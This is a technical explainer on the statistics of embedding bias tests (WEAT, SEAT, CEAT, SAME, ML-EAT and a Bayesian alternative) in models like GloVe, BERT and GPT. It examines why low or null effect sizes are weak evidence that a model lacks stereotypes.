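May and colleagues were also cautious about the low scores, because some of the results seemed inconsistent with each other. One of the original tests measures whether mathematics is closer than the arts to male terms, and another does the same for science. The word lists are the same length and the stereotypes are similar, so the p-values should be too. For sentences with GloVe, both were 0.00001, the lowest value the sampling procedure can produce. For BERT, they were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, they were 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. The test is one-sided, so 0.89 means that GPT's association for mathematics went slightly against the stereotype.

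Testing BERT only on science would have shown no significant gender association, even though the mathematics test showed a strong one. This makes it hard to treat a single low score as a finding about gender in general.

May and colleagues found a second anomaly in the three tests of European American and African American names. The word lists get shorter from one test to the next, so if an association exists, it should become harder to detect and the p-values should rise. GloVe's p-values rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 with sentences, but ELMo's fell from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001. May and colleagues inferred that ELMo gave very different vectors to words with similar meanings, so its vectors did not represent "pleasant" as one coherent concept.

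That inference no longer holds for ELMo, because the faulty code used letters in place of words, which affected all of ELMo's scores. The mismatch between mathematics and science in BERT and GPT doesn't depend on that code and remains the better evidence.

### The argument that SEAT cannot detect absence

May and colleagues conclude from these results that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence", which is the paper's best-known claim. Their argument has three premises, which differ in strength and in the models they cover.

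One premise is that the tests cover only a few stereotypes, all chosen from a US perspective. This is true, and a more recent result shows how much it can matter. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) describes a model for job-related text and uses SEAT to check it for gender bias. One variant scored 0.342 on career and family, which was not significant, and 1.508 on engineering and the arts, which was. Both tests used the same sentences about men and women and differed only in the attributes. Because the tests cover so few stereotypes, we can't conclude from them that a model has no gender bias, but the narrow coverage doesn't explain why a score for a stereotype they do cover might be wrong.

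The second premise is that BERT's developers trained it on ordinary text and took no specific steps to keep bias out. GloVe was also trained on ordinary text, and it clearly shows these stereotypes. It would be surprising if BERT had avoided them by accident, so a low score more likely means that the test missed an association than that there was none to find. This argument is strong for the BERT of 2018 but weaker for a deliberately debiased model, because there is reason to expect a real reduction in bias.

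*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) argues that fine-tuning (further training on new data) reshapes the space of vectors, so a SEAT-style score may change even when the model's bias has not. For example, shifting all the vectors in one direction can change the score because it changes the cosines between them, although rotating them all together leaves every cosine the same.

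Their last premise is that the encoder may not represent a set of words as a single concept. If BERT doesn't represent the eight science words as a group, we can learn little about science from their average, and eight other words could give another result. May and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The templates may carry more meaning than they seem to, for instance because some are far more common in text than others, or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for these models. This premise applies to debiased models as much as to any other. It also weakens the evidence from high scores. May and colleagues accept that the biases SEAT finds may not extend beyond the words and sentences in the test, so "can detect presence" refers only to presence in those sentences.

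The paper also describes SEAT as having only "positive predictive ability", meaning that a significant result is evidence of an association, but a non-significant result is not evidence that there is none. This is different from positive predictive value, a statistical term for the share of a test's positive results that are correct. If 100 people test positive for a disease and 90 of them have it, the positive predictive value is 0.9. Calculating this for SEAT would require a collection of encoders already known to be biased or unbiased, which May and colleagues did not have.

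### Using the word's own vector

Later researchers tested whether SEAT's design was hiding associations. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) kept SEAT's templates but dropped the pooling. For "This is Adam", they used the vector for "Adam", which still depends on the rest of the sentence, instead of a vector for the whole sentence.

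For the smaller "base" version of BERT, using word vectors instead of sentence vectors changed the score on gender and career from −0.74 to 0.67. The score rose from 0.11 to 1.02 on science and the arts, and from 0.30 to 0.98 on male and female names with typical occupations. Some scores fell, such as the association of male names with pleasantness, which went from a significant 0.68 to −0.44. Tan and Celis therefore recommend that anyone debiasing a model check both kinds of vector.

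The large version of BERT, shown in the table above, scored near zero on the gender tests. Its word vectors scored −0.04 on careers and −0.08 on science, so pooling alone does not explain the low scores. On race, however, 58% of the 31 tests gave significant positive results, counting each kind of vector as a separate test. Base BERT had the same share. Large BERT's low gender scores therefore can't be used to draw conclusions about race.

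### CEAT: sampling sentences that people wrote

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, objected to SEAT's templates. If a word's vector changes with its context, a handful of artificial sentences gives only a few of the possible effect sizes. Even with five words in each of the four lists and two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways to choose one sentence for every word, and each can give a different d. Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) estimates the whole distribution of effect sizes.

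CEAT draws sentences containing the test words from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014. In each round it picks one sentence at random for every word, takes the word's own vector from that sentence and calculates an ordinary WEAT effect size. After 10,000 rounds it combines the results in a weighted average:

combined effect size = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in round i, Vᵢ is the variance of the word associations within that round, and σ² is the estimated variance between rounds. Medical researchers use the same method, called a random-effects model, to combine trials whose true effects may differ.

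Guo and Caliskan ran every test twice, once with sentences drawn separately for each model and once with the same sentences for all models. BERT scored 0.44 and 0.31 on names and pleasantness, and 0.92 and 0.41 on gender and career. These scores are clearly above the 0.05 and 0.08 from SEAT, but they aren't directly comparable, because CEAT used base BERT and word vectors while SEAT used large BERT and the start marker. The choice of sentences also affects the scores. The paper describes the two sampling methods as giving similar scores, but one of BERT's career scores is more than twice the other.

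For GPT, however, scores were lower with CEAT's natural sentences than with SEAT's sentences. The score on names was about −0.1 instead of 0.19, and the score on careers was between 0.11 and 0.19 instead of 0.35, so using natural sentences does not always raise the score.

CEAT also includes tests for people who belong to two groups at once. One compares the names of African American women and European American men, using stereotypes that psychologists had collected from volunteers. BERT scored 0.77 and 0.98. BERT had scored −0.17 on SEAT's angry Black woman test, but that test compares Black women with white women and uses different adjectives, so both results can be right.

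Nearly all of CEAT's results are statistically significant, including an effect size of 0.01. The p-value depends heavily on how many rounds the researcher runs. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000, no effect size in the main tests changed by as much as 0.1, but five results stopped being significant. A significant result shows only that the average over Reddit sentences is not exactly zero for these particular words, not whether other words would give the same answer.

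### Three methods on one model

Husse and Spitz reran all three methods on base BERT, which removes the differences between models. The table lists the originally published effect size, followed by theirs. The CEAT results are from the version that uses the same sentences for all models.

| Association | SEAT (sentence vectors, templates) | Word vectors, templates | CEAT (word vectors, Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
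| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 0.30, then 0.93 | 1.00, then 1.08 | 0.64, then 0.72 |
| European / African American names, pleasantness | 0.02, then 0.68 | 0.93, then 0.81 | 0.31, then 0.20 |
| Male / female names, career and family | −0.34, then 1.05 | 0.67, then 0.47 | 0.41, then 0.35 |

When Husse and Spitz repeated the tests, CEAT and the word-vector method gave similar results to before, but SEAT's score for gender and career changed from −0.34 to 1.05. Tan and Celis had obtained −0.74 with supposedly the same procedure. The letters-for-words error affected only ELMo, so it can't be the cause. Husse and Spitz suggest that the change came from using a cleaned-up set of templates and a slightly different version of the model. If details that small can turn a negative score into a large positive one, the original low scores for base BERT are not good evidence that it lacked the stereotypes.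 Husse and Spitz did not rerun large BERT, so its scores of 0.05 and 0.08 have been neither confirmed nor overturned.

The rerun also gave mixed evidence for the complaint about templates. Across the models, Husse and Spitz found larger effects on average with templates than with Reddit comments, but more of the results were significant with Reddit comments. Sentence vectors tended to give lower scores than word vectors, as Tan and Celis had argued, but for base BERT on gender and career, sentence vectors gave higher scores.

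Guo and Caliskan conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of their four models. They suggest that the more a model adapts each vector to its context, the weaker its general stereotypes become. When Husse and Spitz added two newer models, OPT and BLOOM, that pattern disappeared. The positive controls suggest a simpler explanation for GPT-2's result, which is that the test may not reliably detect associations in that model. GPT-2's CEAT scores for flowers and insects were only 0.14 and 0.21. Its scores for musical instruments and weapons were −0.27 and −0.21, which would mean that it associates weapons more strongly with pleasantness. BLOOM scored 0.00 on gender and career, which alone would suggest no bias, but it also scored only 0.08 on flowers and insects.

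## How an effect size of zero can hide associations

An effect size of zero means that the words in X and the words in Y have the same average association. Individual words can still have strong associations if these cancel out within each group or are all in the same direction. Since the effect size d is a ratio, it can also be small when the difference between the two averages is large.

### Cancellation, common lean and rescaling

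Suppose A contains male terms and B contains female terms, so a job title with a positive word association is closer to the male terms. The table shows invented word associations for tests with two job titles in each target list. The standard deviations use the number of words as the divisor.

| | X | Y | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.10, −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
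| Common lean | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.11, 0.09 | 0 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 0.003, 0.001 | −0.001, −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0022 | 1.79 |
| Wide gap | 0.5, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Identical scores | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For the cancellation row, suppose X holds two hospital jobs, "surgeon" at 0.10 and "nurse" at −0.10, and Y holds two school jobs, "principal" at 0.10 and "teacher" at −0.10. None of the four words is neutral, but the hospital jobs are no more associated with men on average than the school jobs, so d is zero. If the researcher had grouped "surgeon" with "principal" and "nurse" with "teacher", d would have been 2. WEAT can only detect a stereotype that matches how the researcher divided the words.

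In the "common lean" row, all four jobs are closer to the male terms, by about the same amount in each list. Adding the same constant to every word's association leaves the gap between the averages and the spread unchanged, so d does not depend on how far the words lean as a whole. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, call this shared lean "skew" and prove that WEAT's effect size is not sensitive to it.

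Multiplying every word association by the same positive number also leaves d unchanged, because the gap and the standard deviation change by the same factor. The tiny associations in the narrow gap row therefore give the same d of 1.79 as associations of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 would. In the wide gap row, the gap is 50 times larger but d is only 0.49, because the jobs' associations differ more within each list than between the lists.

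Dividing by the spread is useful because it makes the effect size measure how consistently the two lists differ. In the wide gap row, one job in X leans strongly female and one in Y leans strongly male, so you can infer little about a job's association from which list it is on. But people often misread the effect size as the amount of bias when they check a debiasing method. A method that shrank every association to a tenth of its size would leave d unchanged, while one that scattered the words within each list but kept the gap the same would bring d closer to zero.

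When all the word associations are identical, d is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Schröder and colleagues call this "highly problematic", because it includes the ideal case in which every word is perfectly neutral. Exact ties are rare on a computer, but near-ties can be just as bad. If a debiasing method removed the whole direction from B to A from every target vector, the associations would differ only by rounding errors, and d could be anywhere between −2 and 2.

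### Two requirements for a bias score

In their 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues ask what a score would need for researchers to compare models with it safely, and they define two properties. They write s(t, Aᵢ) for the mean cosine similarity between a target word t and the attribute words for social group i. A score b is "unbiased-trustworthy" if it takes its no-bias value b₀ only when every target word is equally close to every group:

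b = b₀ if and only if s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for every target word t and every pair of groups i and j

A score is "magnitude-comparable" if, for a fixed number of target words, its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute words. Different models give the same attribute words different embeddings, so without this property the score's range would change from model to model.

The word association s(w, A, B) is trustworthy, since it is zero only when w is equally close to A and B. But it isn't comparable, because it cannot exceed |â − b̂|, the distance between the averages of the two attribute lists. Schröder and colleagues measured this distance in ten models with 25 pairs of gender terms and reported values from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet value cannot be right, because the averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. That casts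 doubt on the other measurements too, but the limit on s(w, A, B) follows from the formula alone.

The effect size is comparable but not trustworthy. It is comparable because its limits are −2 and 2 whatever the attribute words are. To prove that it isn't trustworthy, Schröder and colleagues take four target words, with t₁ and t₂ in X and t₃ and t₄ in Y. The words t₁ and t₃ have the same word association, and t₂ and t₄ share a different one. Both lists then have the same average, so d is zero whatever the two values are. If the values are 0.10 and −0.10, the associations within each list cancel. If they are 0.12 and 0.08, all four words lean toward the same attribute set, and d is still zero.

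The proof also shows that such vectors exist. With one attribute word on each side, a and b, and all vectors scaled to length 1, t₁ and t₃ have the same word association whenever t₁ − t₃ is perpendicular to a − b, even if they are far apart in every other direction. The 2021 draft illustrates this with "engineer" and "secretary", drawn in different places but with the same relative closeness to "he" and "she".

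Schröder and colleagues describe magnitude-comparability as a necessary condition for comparing models, but it guarantees only that two scores have the same minimum and maximum possible values. The narrow gap and wide gap tests both use the scale from −2 to 2, yet the test with the much smaller gap gets the much higher score.

### Better separation, lower score

Schröder and colleagues found a similar reversal in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They calculated word associations for stereotypically male and female job titles, using 25 attribute words for each gender. The male and female jobs were clearly separate in a small selection of titles but only almost separable in a larger one. Most people would say the bias was more obvious in the small selection, but that selection had the lower effect size.

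The experiment compares two word selections in one model, so it doesn't show that d would rank two models wrongly on the same words. Schröder and colleagues also accept that large differences in d probably reflect real differences in bias. d was correctly low in GPT, where male and female jobs had similar word associations. They conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming a bias but not for measuring its size.

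How low can d go when the lists are completely separate, meaning that every word in X has a higher word association than every word in Y? The lowest value occurs when one word in X scores far above all the others, which are nearly level. With m words in each list, d then comes close to

2 / √(2m − 1)

If two word lists don't overlap in their associations, the effect size is at least about 0.5 for eight words per list and 0.3 for 25. A smaller effect size therefore shows that the lists overlap. For example, BERT scored 0.22 in the SEAT study's test of single flower and insect names, which has 25 words per list, so at least one insect must have been at least as strongly associated with the pleasant words as one of the flowers was.

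If the two lists' association scores do not overlap, no regrouping of the words can produce a larger test statistic than the real one. An exact permutation test then gives its lowest possible p-value, even if d is only 0.5. The two measures are usually closely linked, but here the single extreme word keeps the regrouped results from following a normal curve. A normal approximation with eight words per list would give a p-value of about 0.15. Schröder and colleagues recommend always reporting the p-value alongside the effect size, and this case is a good reason to calculate it exactly.

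### Does one biased word make a list biased?

The proof that d isn't trustworthy depends on a strict definition of bias. Schröder and colleagues count a list of target words as biased if even one of its words is closer to one social group than to another, because individual associations can be harmful even when they cancel out on average. This is persuasive for job titles. A program that reads a nurse's résumé uses the vector for "nurse", and the applicant isn't helped if "surgeon" is closer to the other group.

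Someone who prefers averages could reply that cosines almost never match exactly, so practically every list of real words is biased by this definition. The definition also doesn't set a threshold for how much bias is too much. Any score that subtracts one average from another will also fail the requirement, because averages always allow some cancellation. The theorem shows that d cannot establish that every word in a list is neutral, and Caliskan and colleagues did not design it to do that.

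The definition also assumes that the attribute lists represent social groups and that the target words ought to be neutral between them. These assumptions fit the original tests on mathematics, science and the arts, where the attributes are male and female terms. If mathematics and the arts were both closer to the male terms than to the female terms by the same amount, d would be zero, and a reader could miss both associations.

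In the tests on names, however, the social groups are in the target lists. If European American and African American names were equally close to the pleasant words, d would be zero, correctly indicating that the vectors favour neither group. Both groups of names would lean towards pleasantness, but that isn't a racial bias. Cancellation is more worrying in these tests, because two groups of names could have the same average association while some names in one group were much closer to unpleasant words than any in the other.

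Even when the attributes are gender terms, both target lists may lean toward the same attribute list for reasons that have little to do with gender. For example, one attribute list may contain more frequent words than the other. Comparing the two target lists helps to remove this shared lean, so it is partly an advantage that WEAT does not detect it.

### One word in each list always gives the maximum

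The same arithmetic can produce impressive scores from almost nothing. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that with one word in each target list, d is always 2 or −2. Call the two word associations s₁ and s₂. The top of the fraction is s₁ − s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = ±2

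The size of the difference cancels out and only its sign is left. With the n − 1 version of the standard deviation, d is always 1.41 or −1.41, except in an exact tie, where it is undefined.

Ethayarajh and colleagues demonstrate this with "door" and "curtain". "Door" was the more male of the two when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female when they were "woman" and "man". In both cases d was 2, the maximum, although the test statistics were only 0.021 and 0.071, respectively. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", a test statistic of 0.001 was enough to produce the same d.

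They also describe these results as highly significant, with p-values of 0, but a test with only two target words can't give real statistical evidence. The words can be assigned to the two target sets in only two ways, so WEAT's formula gives a p-value of 0 if the association is positive and 0.5 if it is negative. The SEAT rule, which counts ties, would give 0.5 and 1.

The original ten tests have at least six words in each target list, so none has this problem in its extreme form. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this proof and a second one about word frequency to argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. But cancellation and common lean can also make WEAT miss associations, so the direction of the error depends on the vectors and the words.

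### Averaging absolute values: the SAME score

One remedy is to stop opposite associations from cancelling. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, put all the target words into a single list T and divide each word association by |â − b̂|. That leaves the cosine between the word and the direction from B to A. The score is the average of the absolute values:

SAME(T) = mean of |cos(t, â − b̂)| over all t in T

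SAME lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if every word is neutral. Schröder and colleagues prove that it is trustworthy and magnitude-comparable. It resembles an older score, Direct Bias, which also averages absolute cosines. Direct Bias finds the gender direction with principal component analysis, and in BERT, two unusual word pairs out of 25 largely determined that direction. SAME instead uses the difference between the averages of the two attribute lists.

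The 2021 draft also proposes a "skew" score, which is the mean of the signed cosines, and a "stereotype" score, which is their standard deviation. The table gives all of these scores for the invented tests above, taking |â − b̂| to be 1 for simplicity. The last row has the same four jobs as the cancellation row, but with "surgeon" and "principal" in X and "nurse" and "teacher" in Y.

| | d | SAME | Skew | Stereotype |
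|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Common lean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| Narrow gap | 1.79 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Wide gap | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Identical scores | undefined | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cancellation, regrouped | 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

SAME detects the associations that d misses and puts the narrow gap and the wide gap in the expected order. Skew and stereotype distinguish associations in the same direction from associations in opposite directions. But none of the three changes when the jobs move between X and Y, because none uses the grouping. SAME is therefore a poor substitute for WEAT in the tests on names. If all the European American names scored 0.10 and all the African American names scored −0.10, SAME would be 0.10, and it would still be 0.10 if the positive and negative scores were unrelated to race.

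SAME also cannot distinguish a stereotype from its reverse, and Schröder and colleagues suspect that this made it less accurate in one of their experiments. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences, to measure how often each model gave the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability. They then checked whether scores calculated from the vectors could identify the more biased of two models. WEAT was right every time for gender but never for age, while SAME was right 17% of the time for gender and 75% for age. These comparisons covered only models with unusually high or low bias, and across all 26 models WEAT had no significant correlation with the CrowS-Pairs results, so its perfect score on gender may be luck.

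A SAME score of zero would be reassuring, but it almost never occurs. In a 300-dimensional space, a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any fixed direction, so a SAME score of 0.05 there could be pure noise. To interpret a low score, a researcher would need to know how unrelated words score in the same model.

### Scoring each word and each group separately

Another remedy is to report the parts of the comparison between groups as well as the overall result. One way is to use single-category WEAT, which scores individual words. Caliskan and colleagues called it WEFAT and compared the scores with employment figures. It would show "surgeon" leaning male and "nurse" leaning female in the cancellation example, and four words leaning male in the common lean example.

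The single-word score has the same rescaling problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of the word's own cosines. Suppose a word has cosines of 0.502 and 0.501 with two male terms and 0.499 and 0.498 with two female terms. The averages differ by only 0.003, but the standard deviation is about 0.0016, so the score is 1.90, close to the maximum of 2.

*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) reports results at three levels. The top level is WEAT's usual comparison of two target groups. The middle level gives an effect size for each target group across the two attribute lists, and the bottom level gives the association between each target group and each attribute list. Each target group can lean towards A, B or neither, so two groups can produce nine patterns. Researchers can then distinguish results that would look alike from d alone.

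In the common lean example, the middle level would show that both lists of jobs lean male. It would not reveal the cancellation, because "surgeon" and "nurse" balance out within the hospital list, as "principal" and "teacher" do within the school list. Finding those associations requires scores for single words. Because a group's effect size is a ratio, it can also be large when the underlying cosines barely differ, as with the word whose cosines are between 0.498 and 0.502.

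## How many words are tested, and which ones

WEAT can miss an association because its word lists are short, even when no associations cancel out. With only eight words in each list, random regroupings of the words often score high too, so the real grouping's score may not be statistically significant in the permutation test.

### How large a score chance can produce

Suppose there are m words in each target list, 2m in all, and let σ be the standard deviation of their word associations. Shuffle the words, then deal m of them to X and the rest to Y. When you draw m items from 2m without replacement, the mean of X has a variance of

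σ²/m × (2m − m)/(2m − 1) = σ²/(2m − 1)

The mean of Y lies just as far from the overall mean on the other side. The gap between the two means is therefore twice the deviation of X, and its standard deviation is 2σ/√(2m − 1). Dividing by σ turns the gap into an effect size:

standard deviation of d under random regrouping = 2/√(2m − 1)

The version of d that divides by n − 1 gives √(2/m), which is slightly smaller. In a normal curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and 1% lies more than 2.326 above it, which gives these thresholds for the original tests:

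| Words per target list | Tests | Standard deviation of d by chance | Significant at 5% above | Significant at 1% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mental and physical disease | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| 8 | Gender (three tests), age | 0.52 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 16 | Names from the hiring study | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 25 | Flowers and insects, instruments and weapons | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 32 | Names from the IAT | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

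An effect size of 0.5, medium by Cohen's convention, is statistically significant only with 23 or more words per list. In the gender tests, even a large effect size of 0.8 is not significant.

A test's power is its chance of giving a significant result when an association exists. Suppose the words in each list are drawn at random from a large stock of suitable words, and the two stocks differ by 0.8 on Cohen's scale. Power is then about 48% with eight words per list and about 88% with 25. For a difference of 0.5, power is about 26% and 55%, and reaching 80% takes about 50 words per list.

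Researchers have drawn conclusions from scores just under these thresholds. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) compared GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, on a web crawl and on tweets. The Twitter vectors scored 0.8 on the age test and 0.7 on the disease test, compared with 1.2 and 1.3 for the Wikipedia vectors. Neither Twitter score was significant, and they wrote that these biases were "not even significantly present" in the tweets. The scores may well be lower because people write differently on Twitter, but a score of 0.8 with eight words per list is poor evidence that an association is missing.

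### Associations that run the other way

The thresholds apply only to positive scores, because WEAT's test is one-sided. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, ELMo scored −0.40 on European American and African American names, with a p-value of 0.95. With 32 names per list, that is 1.6 standard deviations below zero, so a test for the opposite association would have given a p-value of about 0.05. With sentences, ELMo scored −0.38 with a p-value of 1, which is more than four standard deviations below zero if each sentence counts as a separate item.

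Because of the programming error described earlier, these numbers are not evidence about ELMo itself. But for any model, a table that marks only significant results would show a strong reversed association the same way as no association. A two-sided test would detect the reversal, but it raises the threshold for eight words per list from 0.85 to about 1.01.

### Why more sentences are not more words

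SEAT turns each name into eight sentences, which makes the lists longer but adds no new names. In the angry Black woman test, GloVe scored 1.10 with 15 single names per list and 0.62 with the 120 sentences made from them. Only the lower score stayed significant after the correction for multiple tests, because the standard deviation expected by chance falls from 0.37 for 15 items to 0.13 for 120.

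However, the eight sentences about Keisha all contain the same name. If the vector for "Keisha" happens to lie near "loud", most of the eight sentences will too. The permutation test ignores this, because it can put "This is Keisha." in one group and "Keisha is here." in the other. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent items that such clustered data are worth. With m names, k templates and an average correlation ρ between sentences about the same name, it is

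mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The 120 sentences carry as much information as about 27 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and as much as 15 if ρ is 1. A simple fix is to average each name's association over its templates, then regroup the names instead of the sentences.

A low score also applies only to the words tested. BERT's score of 0.05 for names came from 256 sentences per list, but those sentences used only 64 names. The score is precise for those names because there were so many sentences, but it doesn't show how BERT represents other names.

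### What correcting for multiple tests costs

May and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values of all k tests from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below α/k, where α is the chosen significance level, the next below α/(k − 1), and so on until one fails. With α at 0.01 and 100 tests, the first p-value must be below 0.0001. Two lists of eight words can be grouped in 12,870 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12,870, and a test can pass at that threshold only if the real grouping scores higher than every other one. If more than 128 tests remain, an eight-word test cannot pass, because the threshold is then below 1/12,870.

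The correction makes researchers who report biases less likely to raise false alarms. It also means that more real associations are labelled "not significant", which makes it easier for someone hoping to report that a model has no bias to do so.

### Intervals and equivalence tests

A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no association, but they may also be compatible with a large one. An interval shows how large. Near zero, d has a standard error of about √(2/m) if the words are a random sample, so an approximate 90% interval is

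d ± 1.645 × √(2/m)

BERT scored 0.21 on the gender and career test with eight single names per list. The interval around this score runs from −0.61 to 1.03, which includes a medium reverse association, no association and a strong stereotype. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because psychologists chose the words by hand and the interval's formula accounts only for the target words.

Medical researchers use an equivalence test to support a claim that two things are practically the same. They first state a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject any effect above the margin and one to reject any effect below its negative. At the 5% level, both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Researchers must set the margin before seeing the score, because afterwards they could always choose one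 wide enough for the tests to succeed.

The table shows how many words per target list WEAT would need.

| Margin for d | Fewest words if the measured d is exactly 0 | Words for an 80% chance of passing if the true d is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 61 | 191 |
| 0.2 | 136 | 429 |

None of the original tests has enough words to show that an effect size is within 0.3 of zero. With eight words per list, even a measured d of exactly zero would rule out only effect sizes beyond about 0.82 in either direction.

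The longest lists give more precise estimates. BERT's effect size of −0.11, for 32 single names per list, has an interval from −0.52 to 0.30. A stereotyped effect size above 0.30 is therefore unlikely for names of this kind. The result narrowly fails an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5, but only because the interval extends slightly too far in the reversed direction. Even passing the equivalence test would have been weak evidence about race, because BERT also failed the flower test with single words. Because d is a ratio, a margin for the gap between average cosines would be easier to interpret, for instance as a fraction of the gap between flowers and insects in the same model.

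### Using every cosine instead of averages

WEAT averages the cosines for each target word before doing any statistics, so it doesn't use the variation among attribute words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that this produces false confidence. They simulated unbiased data for tests with eight words in each of the four lists, drawing every cosine at random from the same normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 0.08). One sample had an effect size of 1.27, and they report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated samples had scores at least as extreme.

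That percentage doesn't fit the set-up. With eight words per list, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a score at least 1.27 from zero should occur in about 1% of samples or fewer. The permutation test also has its intended false-positive rate of 5% on data like these. The simulation therefore doesn't show that WEAT produces too many significant results. But Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak are right that testing only eight or so attribute words leaves a lot of uncertainty about any others.

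Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats every cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) as a data point. Each target word has an average distance to four kinds of attribute: those from its own stereotype, those from other stereotypes, neutral words such as "rattlesnake", and words for human traits or activities with no stereotype attached. For a target word w and attributes from its own stereotype, the model is

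distance ~ Normal(a_w, σ), with a_w ~ Normal(ā, σ_a) and ā ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

Here a_w is the average for that word and ā is the average over all target words. The last part expresses the expectation, set before seeing the data, that most words are roughly unrelated. The result is a range of plausible values for every word and every kind of attribute. The neutral and human words act as control groups, which WEAT lacks.

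The ranges were wide. For mathematics and the arts in vectors trained on Reddit, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak saw no reason to think the distances differed systematically. For flowers and insects, the associated attributes were somewhat closer, but their distances differed very little from those of neutral words. On a longer list of gender stereotypes, also with the Reddit vectors, the stereotyped jobs were about 0.6 away from the gender words, compared with about 0.9 for the control words. But jobs stereotyped as male and jobs stereotyped as female were about equally close to words for either gender.

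They conclude that short lists usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias. The same argument applies to claims that bias is absent. They compare groups by checking whether the ranges overlap, which they admit is crude, since two averages can differ clearly even if their ranges overlap a little. Their model also has no term for individual attribute words, so it cannot account for one that is unusually close to everything.

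Scores for individual words were useful in examining a debiasing method. After debiasing for religion, the overall averages for the different kinds of attribute moved closer together, as intended, and a single score would have shown only this improvement. But the relative distances for the word "muslim" did not change.

### How much a null result should change your mind

A non-significant result is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose you are 90% sure that a model has a certain stereotype, because its developers trained it on ordinary text. You run a test that detects half of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of unbiased models. The 50% is close to the power of an eight-word test when the true difference is large. If the result is not significant, the probability that the model has the stereotype becomes

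(0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.545 ≈ 0.83

The null result has lowered your confidence from 90% to 83%, whereas a significant result would have raised it to 99%. May and colleagues' statement that SEAT cannot detect the absence of bias is mostly right but slightly too strong, because a null result is still weak evidence of absence.

How much a null result lowers the probability of bias depends on the test's power. With a 25-word test, which has 88% power, the same null result would lower a 90% probability to about 53%. If the test detects real bias no more often than it gives false alarms, which is a reasonable worry when a model fails the flower test, the probability stays at 90%.

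The conclusion also depends on what you believed beforehand. If you thought the chance of a remaining stereotype was only 50% because a debiasing method had been applied, a null result on the eight-word test would lower it to about 34%. Three independent null results would lower a 90% chance to about 57%, but the WEAT tests are not independent, since they use the same vectors and often the same words.

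### The same question with different words

All of this assumes that other suitable words would give similar scores. The "door" and "curtain" example shows that they may not, because the choice of gender words determined which came out as more male. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried "girlish" and "boyish", which gave an effect size of −2 and a p-value of 0.5, and they labelled the result inconclusive. These words in fact put "door" closer to the male side, as "masculine" and "feminine" had, but the one-sided test did not detect this because the female word came first. They found a similar reversal for "bowtie" and "corsage", but only by comparing "girly" with "masculine", which are not natural opposites.

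They chose these pairs deliberately, so the examples show that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) compared four measures that use such pairs and found that the scores depended heavily on which pair the researcher chose and on whether a word was singular or plural.

Longer lists average out some of these quirks, but a list of eight words averages out few. Replacing one target word with another whose association is two standard deviations lower reduces d by about 0.25 if the list has eight words, and by about 0.06 if it has 32. The eight science words in WEAT include "Einstein" and "NASA", and the arts words in the same test include "Shakespeare". "Einstein" may lean male simply because he was a man. The mathematics list contains no people, but it includes "addition", and the phrase "in addition"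 probably has a large influence on that word's vector. Such details may partly explain why BERT scored so differently on mathematics and science.

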